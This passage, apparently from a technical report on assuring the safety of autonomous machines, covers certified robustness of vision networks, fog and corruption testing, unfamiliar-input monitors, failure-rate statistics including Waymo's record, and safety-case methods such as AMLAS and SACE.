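The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved this result.

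The guarantee works because a small alteration moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. For an alteration of size d, the winning share p can fall at worst to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, and an alteration of size 0.3 can cut the winning share from 90 percent to about 75 percent, still a majority. At a size of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, the share could fall to 50 percent, so the guarantee no longer holds.

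Testers cannot run the network on every possible noisy copy, so they estimate p from a sample and use a cautious lower value. The guarantee then holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9 percent.

Testers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed network classifies correctly with at least a given radius. No single noise level σ gives good results at every radius, because small radii need little noise and large radii need a lot. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed network to choose the noise for each image. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii, and the method needs about 60 percent more computing. On ImageNet it achieved relative gains over earlier methods of 8.6 percent at a radius of 0.5, 17.1 percent at 1.0 and 9.1 percent at 1.5. A relative gain of 17.1 percent could mean a rise from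 40 to 47 percent of images.

Many recent methods also clean up the noisy copies with an image-generating model before classifying them. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that this model misestimates the noise and leaves subtle errors in the images. They trained the classifier on the most damaging misestimates and report the best certified accuracy so far on three standard tasks, including ImageNet.

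### What the radius says about a pedestrian in fog

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An alteration of size 0.64, spread evenly, changes each value by 0.64 ÷ √150,528 = 0.00165 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is 0.42 of a grey level on the usual 255-level scale, less than an ordinary image file can record. An attacker could instead change about 18 percent of the values by one full level each. Even at a radius of 1.5, an evenly spread alteration changes each value by slightly less than one level.

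Fog that shifts every value by 40 levels alters an image by a distance of about 61, which is 95 times the certified radius. Collecting more votes would not close the gap, because even if 100,000 noisy copies all gave the same answer, testers could certify a radius of only about 1.9 with 99.9 percent confidence. Adding more noise wouldn't work either. At p = 0.9, the noise would need a standard deviation 47 times the whole range from black to white, and no network could recognise anything in such images.

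The certificate is therefore almost no evidence of how well the network detects a pedestrian in fog, which only a different test can show. Better mathematics cannot increase the certified radius much, because the 2019 theorem also shows that the vote shares alone are not enough to certify any larger region.

A more promising approach is to describe the change by its cause. ISO/IEC's standard on formal methods gives the example of all images produced by rotating a photo of a car by up to 5 degrees. Engineers could similarly describe simulated fog by a single number for its density and try to prove that the network still detects the person at every density up to a limit. The proof would cover large pixel changes, but only for that photo and that simulation.

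### Fog, blur and faulty sensors

Researchers usually measure robustness to natural changes by testing a network on a collection of altered images instead of looking for the worst case. The best-known collection, ImageNet-C, applies fifteen kinds of corruption to ImageNet photos, including fog, snow, motion blur and sensor noise, each at five levels of severity. Testers divide the network's error rate on each corruption by that of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, and average the fifteen results. This average is called the mean corruption error, and a lower value is better.

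An average can hide a dangerous weakness. A network with an error score of 10 on fourteen corruptions and 80 on fog has a good-looking average of about 15, but a robot using it shouldn't operate in fog. The simulated fog also covers the whole photo regardless of distance, whereas real fog hides a person 30 metres away much more than one at 3 metres. This difference is important for a robot that has to detect people at a particular distance.

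*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) tested 36 vision models on six kinds of change, including ImageNet-C and a set of photos in unfamiliar styles. Models with ten times as much training data failed 3.2 percent less often on average, and models ten times as large failed 13.4 percent less often. Going from the smallest training set (1.2 million images) to the largest (22 billion) therefore corresponds to about the same reduction in failures as making the model ten times as large. Some models trained on smaller, carefully selected collections, including the model DINOv2, also beat models trained on far more images.

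Makers of real machines need images of the conditions those machines will face. The draft third part of ISO/IEC's series on robustness, dated December 2025, describes two ways to get them. Testers can collect pairs of images that differ only in one condition, such as the same person on the same street before and after fog arrives. This isolates the effect of fog but is laborious. Comparing separate sets of images from clear and foggy days is easier, but other things may also differ, such as people's clothes or whether cars have their lights on.

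The draft also requires tests of meaningful combinations of changes, because fog, darkness and a scratched lens may all affect a camera at once. With ten kinds of change at five severities, there are 1,125 combinations of two changes alone, so testers have to choose which ones matter and justify the choice.

Measuring the fall in performance also has a weakness, because it can favour the less safe system. Suppose the acceptable fall is 5 percentage points. A network that detects 98 percent of people in clear weather and 91 percent in fog fails the test, while one that detects 70 percent in clear weather and 68 percent in fog passes. But a robot using the first network would be much safer in fog. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in two models that answer questions about images. Llama 3.2 Vision lost less accuracy under attack than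 LLaVA-1.5, but it started from a lower level. A requirement should therefore set both a maximum fall and a minimum performance in the changed conditions.

### Conditions that the training data left out

Sometimes the robot meets something its makers did not plan for. ISO/IEC distinguishes unusual cases within the conditions a system was designed for from cases outside them. For a system designed to recognise the German spoken in Germany, background chatter is an unusual case within those conditions, and Austrian German is outside them. A change in the proportions of familiar cases also counts as outside. Suppose the delivery robot misses 1 percent of adults and 10 percent of children. If 5 percent of the people it meets are children, it misses 1.45 percent of people overall. On a route past a school, where 60 percent are children, it misses 6.4 percent, although the robot and its miss rate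 for each group are unchanged.

Testers can measure accuracy on such data, but they can only collect conditions that they have thought of. Engineers therefore also build monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs, so that the robot can slow down or ask for help. Conformal prediction, which the previous section used to bound the distance at which the robot detects people, can supply the alarm:

1. Set aside 999 images from the robot's normal conditions and don't use them for training.
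2. Choose a measure of strangeness. One option is to train a second network to compress and rebuild normal images, and to measure how badly it rebuilds each new one.
3. For each new image, calculate its p-value, the share of all 1,000 images (including the new one) that are at least as strange as it is.
4. Raise the alarm if the p-value is 0.01 or less.

If the new image comes from the same conditions as the other 999, it is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 100. This holds for any measure of strangeness, even if the network is poor. The guarantee requires only that the images are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities.

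At ten images a second, however, that allows a false alarm every ten seconds. In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos therefore combines evidence from several p-values. The method is like betting that the images are unfamiliar. In a simple version, each p-value multiplies the stake by 0.5 ÷ √p, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5 and one of 0.64 reduces it by more than a third. If the images are familiar and the p-values independent, the stake stays the same on average, and the chance that it ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1 in 100.

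But successive camera images are not independent. If one odd shadow produces a p-value of 0.01 in ten images in a row, the stake grows almost ten million times, even though the street is normal. Koutsoukos offers two remedies. The monitor can generate several variations of each image and calculate a p-value for each, or it can use only a short window of recent images. With the window, the p-values may no longer be independent, so the guarantee becomes approximate.

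The guarantee also limits only false alarms. How many unfamiliar things the monitor misses depends on the measure of strangeness and has to be tested. In one experiment, Koutsoukos trained a monitor on airport images of aircraft and ground vehicles, then tested it on 3,249 familiar images and 1,135 images of people, which served as the unfamiliar category. The monitor scored about 0.85 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means it would rate a randomly chosen image of a person as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar image about 85 percent of the time. That is useful, but not enough to rely on alone when people's lives are at risk.

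Conformal prediction can also attach a set of possible labels to each answer, with a guarantee that the set contains the right one at least, say, 95 percent of the time. If the set is "person or lamp post", the robot should be careful. But this guarantee also depends on exchangeability, so it can fail when conditions change, and the sets may not reveal the failure. An alarm based on strangeness is a better safeguard here, because a shift in conditions tends to produce the small p-values that trigger it.

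### What ISO/IEC asks testers to do

ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), the overview in part 1 of the 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, sets out a six-step procedure: state the goals, plan the tests, carry them out, analyse the outcome, interpret it, and decide whether the network has met the goals. If it hasn't, testers return to whichever earlier step needs correcting. The plan can combine statistical tests, formal proofs and empirical methods such as field trials, because none of these covers robustness as a whole. CEN and CENELEC adopted the report unchanged in Europe as *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023).

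The overview says "robust to inputs dissimilar to those on which it has been trained" is not a well-defined goal, because a network could meet it completely or not at all depending on the inputs. But its example of a well-defined goal repeats that phrase and adds only that the inputs come from the same domain and that suitable metrics exist. The example doesn't specify how dissimilar the inputs may be or what score is good enough.

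Part 2, a standard published in 2023, is stricter. Testers must describe the domain, the set of inputs the network is meant to handle, by clearly defined attributes such as the size of a face or the angle of the camera. They can then try to prove four kinds of property:

| Property | Question about the delivery robot | What testers need to state |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Does the network still report the person if the image rotates by up to 5 degrees? | The range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property |
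| Sensitivity | How much does the estimated distance change as the light fades? | The range of inputs and the largest acceptable variation |
| Relevance | Does the answer depend on the person and not on the pavement? | The range of inputs and the expected result, or a way of judging it |
| Reachability | Can the moving robot ever come within half a metre of a person? | The starting situations and a model of the surroundings |

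ISO/IEC allows two networks to be compared only if they perform the same task and are tested for the same property over the same domain. It notes that experts may disagree about relevance and suggests that they could settle the matter by vote. Most proofs of stability are local, like those about a single photo in the previous section. Global properties are easier to state when each input has a clear meaning, as with the speeds and angles in a collision-avoidance system.

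Part 3, on statistical methods, was out for comment in Greece from 2 February to 27 March 2026. Under this draft, makers must name the changes the network should withstand, choose a threshold before the assessment and justify it in writing. Choosing the threshold first would prevent makers from picking one to fit their results. They must also repeat the tests on fresh data after the network goes into use. None of the three parts sets thresholds, so they help a maker explain what "appropriate" robustness under Article 15 of the AI Act means for its product, but they don't settle whether an authority should accept that explanation.

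### Does one kind of robustness bring another?

Robustness to one kind of small change often helps with others. Wang's billion-parameter network was trained only against attacks that limit the change to each value, but it beat the best earlier networks trained that way by about 14 and 13 points on two types of attack that instead limit the total size of the change, with that size measured differently for each. Singh, Croce and Hein found that changing the layers that first process the image also improved resistance to these two unfamiliar types of attack.

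Adversarial training helps less consistently with natural changes. Zimmerli found that it helped ResNet50, a type of network, handle changes to the structure of images but not to their colours. Fog hides outlines and washes out colours, so a maker cannot assume that a network trained against attacks will handle it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* also found that resistance to attacks doesn't make a network group objects as people do.

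The maker of an autonomous system has to test each kind of change that matters and report the results separately, because a combined score would let strong results against attackers make up for weak results in fog.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on normal images. Researchers often leave out this drop in accuracy because they compare robust networks only with each other. Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. Against ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the robust networks were less accurate by 3.5 to 17.5 points on average, depending on the task. On ImageNet the average drop was 8.5 points. Only two robust networks did better than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

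If a pedestrian detector lost the same amount of accuracy, it would miss 85 more people in every 1,000 on a clear day. The actual loss could be much smaller, because classifying photos into 1,000 categories is a different task, but the maker should measure it. A network with less resistance to attacks might be safer for a robot that rarely meets attackers but meets pedestrians all day.

Researchers disagree about whether making a network robust inevitably reduces its accuracy. One theoretical analysis found that it does, while other researchers argue that a better definition of robustness or better training could remove the loss. The gap has narrowed. Robust ImageNet networks published in 2019 averaged 25 points below the best ordinary network of the time, and those published in 2024 averaged less than 14 points below it.

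### Do larger models soften both problems?

Some researchers expect larger models and more data to make networks both more accurate and more robust, so that the accuracy lost to robustness training and the uneven carry-over of robustness between kinds of change won't matter much. Wang's results support this for attacks, and Zimmerli's support it for a wider range of changes. Developers can also start adversarial training earlier. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) describes using it from the start, on web images, and again when the model learns to answer questions about images. This made the model more robust than adding the defence only afterwards.

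However, size alone gives little protection against attacks. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) compared three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The original, which had no adversarial training, was not robust. A version with a defended image-processing part was moderately robust, and the version trained with both rounds of *Double Visual Defense* was highly robust. Zimmerli likewise concluded that the quality of the data, the design of the network and the goal of its training matter more than scale.

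The argument is stronger for fog than for attackers, because a larger model was probably trained on more kinds of weather, but an attacker looks for whatever weakness remains. A delivery robot also has to run its network on a small onboard computer and start braking within 0.2 seconds of detecting a person, so the maker may not be able to use a billion-parameter model.

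## How much testing and operating experience is enough?

Tests in fog or under attack measure how a machine copes with conditions that testers chose. To learn how often it fails in ordinary use, people have to run it and count the failures. The worst failures are rare, so their count is usually zero, which is hard to interpret. A delivery robot that has injured nobody in 100 hours may be very safe, or it may not have run long enough for an injury to happen.

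### What a clean record shows

Suppose the robot injures people at a constant rate of λ per hour, and that the injuries are independent of each other. The chance that it runs for n hours without injuring anybody is e^(−λn). Testers can rule out any rate so high that a clean record would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The borderline rate satisfies

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n.

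Under the rule of three, testers who see no event in n hours can be 95 percent confident that the rate is at most about 3/n. The robot's 100 clean hours therefore show only that it injures people no more than about three times in 100 hours, a rate nobody would accept. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have never had a particular adverse event. After 300 operations without one, the risk could still be 1 in 100.

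Aviation authorities allow each kind of catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this rate by the rule of three takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one machine or 340 years for a thousand machines.

Two papers from 1993 examined whether engineers could get round this. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered fixing bugs as testing found them, then extrapolating the improvement. In one earlier experiment, the chance that a program failed on a given input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent as testers removed bugs. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach aviation's level of reliability, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For five similar programs, the time for the last bug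 to appear ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained why software improves more slowly as testing continues. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In tests of one command and control system, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

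Littlewood and Strigini also estimated that if people know nothing else about a system, t hours without a failure give an even chance of another t hours without one. Without other evidence, an even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires observing a billion failure-free hours. They still considered the target sensible, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one failure of a given system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many systems that could fail. But they concluded that nobody could show that complex software met the target.

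### 275 million miles

Human drivers cause deaths far more often than aircraft systems do, so driverless cars have an easier target to meet. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet of driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher, as Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

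That is the minimum, because every death lengthens the test. If deaths occur, testers find the highest expected number of deaths that would still give at least a 5 percent chance of seeing so few, and divide it by the miles driven.

| Deaths during the test | Highest plausible expected number | Miles needed to match human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
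| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

A fleet that is safer than human drivers can easily fail the shortest test, which is to drive 275 million miles without a death. Cars that killed people at half the human rate would cause 1.5 deaths on average over that distance, so they would have only a 22 percent chance of passing. Smaller improvements are even harder to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet 20 percent safer than human drivers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing it.

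Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a system matches the human injury rate. This is why companies can say much more about injuries than about deaths.

### Waymo's record

Kalra and Paddock assumed companies would gather the evidence before carrying the public. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gathered most of its evidence by running a taxi service. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Some counts are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo published.

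| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury, two vehicles at a junction | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |

The differences are much too large to be due to chance. Even for serious injuries, where Waymo has only three crashes, the highest plausible expected number of crashes is 7.75, far below 58.

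Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference. It counts them with serious injuries, so at most three of the crashes it classified were fatal. If none was, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national rate for human drivers in 2013. If all three were, the bound is 2.9. A fleet that causes so few serious injuries probably also kills fewer people than human drivers do, but there is not yet enough data on deaths alone to confirm this. The national rate is also a loose comparison, since it includes rural roads and freeways.

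The comparison depends heavily on how Waymo estimated the human figures. It started from police reports in the areas where it operates, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent. A peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers used the same method on 56.7 million miles.

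Waymo compares its cars with average human drivers, whereas the UN and British rules use a competent and careful driver as the standard. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It has a better answer to the objection that its cars are newer than most. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 90 percent fewer injury claims than recent models with human drivers, and 92 percent fewer than human-driven cars overall.

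IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study from an American road safety institute, broadly agrees. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. By this measure Waymo's cars crashed 68 percent less often than human drivers and had 81 percent fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco the reduction was only 35 percent, whereas Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes there. The figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, and the gap between them shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, its crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers.

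Driving on slow streets may also make Waymo's results look better. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

### A closed lane on Route 101

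Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Waymo staff mentioned more severe collisions on these roads and said that construction and police activity could also differ there.

In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway rides to improve how the cars handled construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles because the software had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. The recall report described more than a dozen such incidents, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Freeway rides resumed in July.

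On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department pointed out that the incidents came after Waymo had made corrections, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. It said that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that there was no collision.

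These events do not contradict Waymo's safety figures, because the figures exclude freeways. Even if the figures included freeways, a car that entered a closure and hit nobody would not add to the count of injury crashes.

A weakness of this kind could stay hidden even after people got hurt. Suppose a car meets a freeway closure once every 10,000 miles, wrongly enters 1 in 100 closures, and injures someone in 1 in 100 of those entries. That is one injury crash per 100 million miles, which would raise Waymo's overall rate by only about 1.5 percent. The average passenger would be almost as safe as before, but road workers, who do not benefit from the good record elsewhere, would face a new danger.

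The rule of three works for such cases if testers count closures rather than miles. To show that a car enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, they must test it at 3,000 closures without a mistake. At one closure every 10,000 miles, that would take 30 million miles of freeway driving, but engineers could stage many of the closures on a test track or simulate them. The staged closures would have to vary as much as real ones do, with missing cones, unlit signs and workers waving traffic through.

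The closures would also have to differ from one another. Waymo's three cars entered the same one, which suggests they had a common weakness. If cars share software, sending a hundred of them past one closure is closer to repeating one test than to running a hundred different ones.

Other weaknesses appeared on city streets, where the figures do apply. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after some passed stopped school buses. It issued another recall of more than 3,000 because some had driven into standing water, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). A regulator who looked only at injury crashes per mile would have had little reason to order any of these repairs.

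### What an update does to the evidence

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software. Strictly, they show how safe those versions were on average, and the current version may be better or worse. Waymo replies that researchers often pool data this way, for example when they study automatic emergency braking across several manufacturers. It adds that much of its mileage is recent, and that dividing the data by version would leave too few miles for each to draw firm conclusions.

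How long it takes to show that a new software version is safer than human drivers depends on the outcome measured. Waymo had driven just over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026 (Quartz, 2026), about 50 million of them in the previous three months, or roughly four million a week. If the whole fleet switched to a new version, one week with eight or fewer injury crashes would show that the version had a lower injury crash rate than human drivers. At its present rate, Waymo would expect about three. Showing the same for deaths would take at least 16 months without a fatal crash, and Waymo's engineers will almost certainly change the software before then.

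A week is also too short to show that an update has made things worse. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes, Waymo would expect about five in the week instead of about three, and chance could easily explain the difference.

Littlewood and Strigini warned that fixing even a minor fault can introduce a new one of any severity, so engineers cannot assume that the repaired program is at least as safe as the old one. One way to gain confidence is to run the new version for a long time. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule of thumb, if it runs for four months without failure and there is no other evidence, it has only about a 50% chance of running four more without failure.

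Engineers do not need to discard all the old evidence after each update. If they change only the software that plans routes, and can show that the change does not affect braking, most of the evidence about braking still applies. They can also repeat earlier tests and release the update to a few cars first. The in-service reports that the UN rules require would help authorities spot a bad update, if the reports identify the software version.

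### Getting more from each test

Simulation can accumulate experience faster. A hundred thousand simulated machines running in real time would cover three billion hours in less than four years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computers had made very long tests feasible for some systems, but noted that testers then have to worry about whether the simulated surroundings are right and whether the program that judges the results is reliable. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simulator leaves out a common situation in which the machine fails, no number of simulated hours can remove that doubt.

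Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, replacing one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who caused it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars avoid human mistakes, but crashes between human drivers are unlikely to include mistakes that only a machine would make.

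Importance sampling makes simulation more efficient by simulating dangerous events more often than they really happen and then correcting for the difference. Suppose that a runner comes round a corner in front of the delivery robot once in 100,000 trips. Engineers simulate 10,000 trips and put a runner in half of them, and the robot hits the runner 50 times. Runners are 50,000 times as common in the simulation as in reality, so the estimated rate is 50 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 50,000, or one collision in ten million trips. Without this method, the engineers would need about 500 million simulated trips to see 50 collisions. The method requires a good estimate of how common runners are, because if they are ten times as common as the engineers think, collisions are also ten times as common as they estimate.

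Surrogate measures are events that happen much more often than crashes and may predict them, such as hard braking or passing very close to another car. If human drivers had 1,000 near misses for each injury crash, a fleet could collect useful data a thousand times as fast by counting near misses. But the ratio may be different for a machine. A robot that never notices people in dark coats doesn't brake before hitting them, so its makers have no near misses to learn from. A surrogate is more convincing when the link to harm is obvious, as with cars entering a road closure where people are working. California acted on this evidence without waiting for an injury.

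Bayesian methods combine test results with what people already had reason to believe, but a confident enough starting belief can produce any answer. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the fact that safety claims are rarely certain. In the conservative version of these methods, an expert makes one modest claim, and assessors assume the worst about everything it leaves open.

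For example, an expert might be 90 percent sure that a program contains no dangerous fault. If the program does contain such a fault but has run for n hours without a failure, the worst case is a rate of about one failure every n hours. A program that failed much more often would probably have failed already, and one that failed much less often would add little risk. The chance of a failure in the next hour is then at most about 0.04/n, compared with about 1/n for somebody with no prior belief.

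Reaching one in a billion would therefore take 40 million clean hours instead of a billion. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would accumulate those hours in ten years. That is still far too long for a test before approval, but a product in service could realistically gain that much experience.

The result depends on the 90 percent figure, which has to be based on the design, the proofs and the record of similar software. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the industry had collected little hard evidence about how well such methods work, and that nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

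## How is the evidence combined into a judgement that a system is trustworthy?

Proofs, robustness tests and trial hours each leave gaps, so a city council cannot judge from any one of them whether the delivery robot deserves a licence. Engineers usually combine them in a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular purpose in particular surroundings.

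A safety case has four parts. Claims are statements that can be true or false, such as "the robot stops in time". Evidence is whatever supports them, such as brake measurements. The argument is the reasoning for why that evidence is enough, and the context is the set of conditions in which the claims should hold. Engineers start with one broad claim and split it into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence. Many draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols in which assumptions have their own shape so reviewers can spot them.

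### A small safety case for the delivery robot

Suppose the council will license the robot if it breaks the half-metre rule with a standing person less than once in 1,000 hours. The robot would operate on the dry pavements of one district, at up to 1.5 metres per second, in clear air or in fog with at least 50 metres of visibility. It meets about 50 standing people an hour. Its designers split the claim that it meets the council's limit into three parts.

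| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops in time if its network detects the person at 1.55 metres or more | The stopping proof, with measurements of the brakes and reaction time | Whether the brakes stay as good as they were |
| In clear air, the network detects people that early | 3,000 hours of street trials without a breach | Up to one breach in 1,000 hours |
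| In fog, the network detects people that early | 300 staged encounters without a late detection | Up to one late detection in 100 |

By the rule of three, the trials are just long enough to show that the system meets the council's limit in clear air. The proof is still useful, even though the trials test the brakes and the network together. If the operator later fits different brakes, engineers can use the proof to recalculate the distance at which the network must detect people and test only that, instead of repeating 3,000 hours of trials.

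The fog test provides the weakest evidence. A network that detects one person in 100 too late would break the rule every two hours on a foggy day. Even if only one hour in 100 is foggy, that means a breach every 200 hours. Testers would need 150,000 clean encounters to support the council's limit in fog, 500 times as many as they have.

An easier option would be for the designers to remove fog from the context. The robot would then stay in its depot on foggy mornings, but the case would need a new claim that the robot detects fog that forms during a trip and parks safely. A complete case would also need branches for wet ground, people walking towards the robot and deliberate interference.

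### AMLAS, a method for learned components

The claims about the camera network are the hardest to support. Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for learned components like this one. It consists of a six-stage process and a template argument for each stage. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through it for a network that detects stop signs for a driverless car:

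1. Scoping. Engineers work out what the car needs from the network. It must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95 percent of camera frames within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in less than 1 percent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
2. Requirements. They translate these needs into something they can measure on a network. Here they require a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed signs, false alarms and errors of position. The network must reach this score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and daylight, and for damaged or partly hidden signs.
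3. Data. The images must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In the example they come from Germany, so engineers remove signs that British roads don't have, and they add artificial images because too few show heavy rain.
4. Learning. Engineers train many candidate networks, log the reasons for their choices, and pick the network with the best balance between missed signs and false alarms.
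5. Verification. Testers use images that played no part in development, including deliberately hard ones, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. They also increase simulated fog until the network fails, then compare that level with the worst fog the car should meet.
6. Deployment. Engineers install the network on the car's computer, which may store its numbers less precisely, and repeat the tests there. They also plan how to monitor the network throughout its working life.

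The stages resemble EASA's learning assurance, but the templates also require engineers to explain why each result is enough. That explanation matters most between stages 1 and 2. Mean average precision pools all the signs, so a network that never detects one sign in 20 could still score above 0.90, and the car would drive past those signs without slowing down. A reviewer would miss this by reading only the score, but could object after reading the justification for using it.

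Stage 3 is also demanding, because engineers need images of every combination of conditions that can really occur. The example has six conditions with three or four levels each, which gives up to 1,728 combinations.

Engineers have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system, a program that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis, and a program that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Use of the cancer program revealed a hazard that its designers had not listed, in which the program recognised a cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue, so the team had to go back to stage 1. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete, public AMLAS safety case for the pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system. Because the system runs only in a simulator and in a narrow range of conditions, the case is a good teaching example but gives little indication of how much work a real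 car would take. Paterson and colleagues leave open how to define precise safety metrics for a network.

### SACE, a method for whole machines

AMLAS takes the safety requirements of the whole machine as given, and York's companion method, SACE, helps engineers derive them. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes eight stages. Engineers define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios, and decide how the machine should behave to stay safe in them. They turn this into detailed requirements, check the design, and look for new failures that the design introduces. They then plan for operation outside the defined context and verify the result.

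The top claim in SACE has two branches, one for safety inside the operating context and one for safety outside it. The delivery robot's designers would need the second branch if they excluded fog from the operating context. Hawkins and colleagues use another delivery robot, in an office, to show the problem with a vague context. If its designers list "doors" without saying what they are made of, they may not notice that a laser scanner can miss glass ones. Similarly, a shuttle bus needs a context that lists children separately from adults. But every extra distinction multiplies the situations that engineers must analyse. Since no list will be complete, designers also have to make the machine cope with situations they did not foresee.

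Engineers using SACE begin with a definition of "sufficiently safe" and have to argue that it is acceptable, but the method leaves the choice of limit to others, such as the council in the robot example.

### Safety cases for driverless vehicles

The best-known standard for such cases is UL 4600, which the American organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. It covers vehicles with no human driver or supervisor. Manufacturers must address a long list of topics in their safety case, but they choose the tests themselves, and the standard sets no maximum crash rate. Chance and colleagues describe it as a standard of care and not a certification procedure.

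Some companies have published outlines of their safety cases. Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, released a framework in 2021. It supports the claim that the vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads with five narrower claims: that the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving and resilient, and that the company is trustworthy. In 2023 Waymo described its approach, which has separate layers for the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and its operation in service. Neither company published all its evidence, so outsiders can notice a missing topic but cannot check most of the claims. The UN rules of June 2026 require a safety case and let the authority review it.

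### Ten claims at 95 percent

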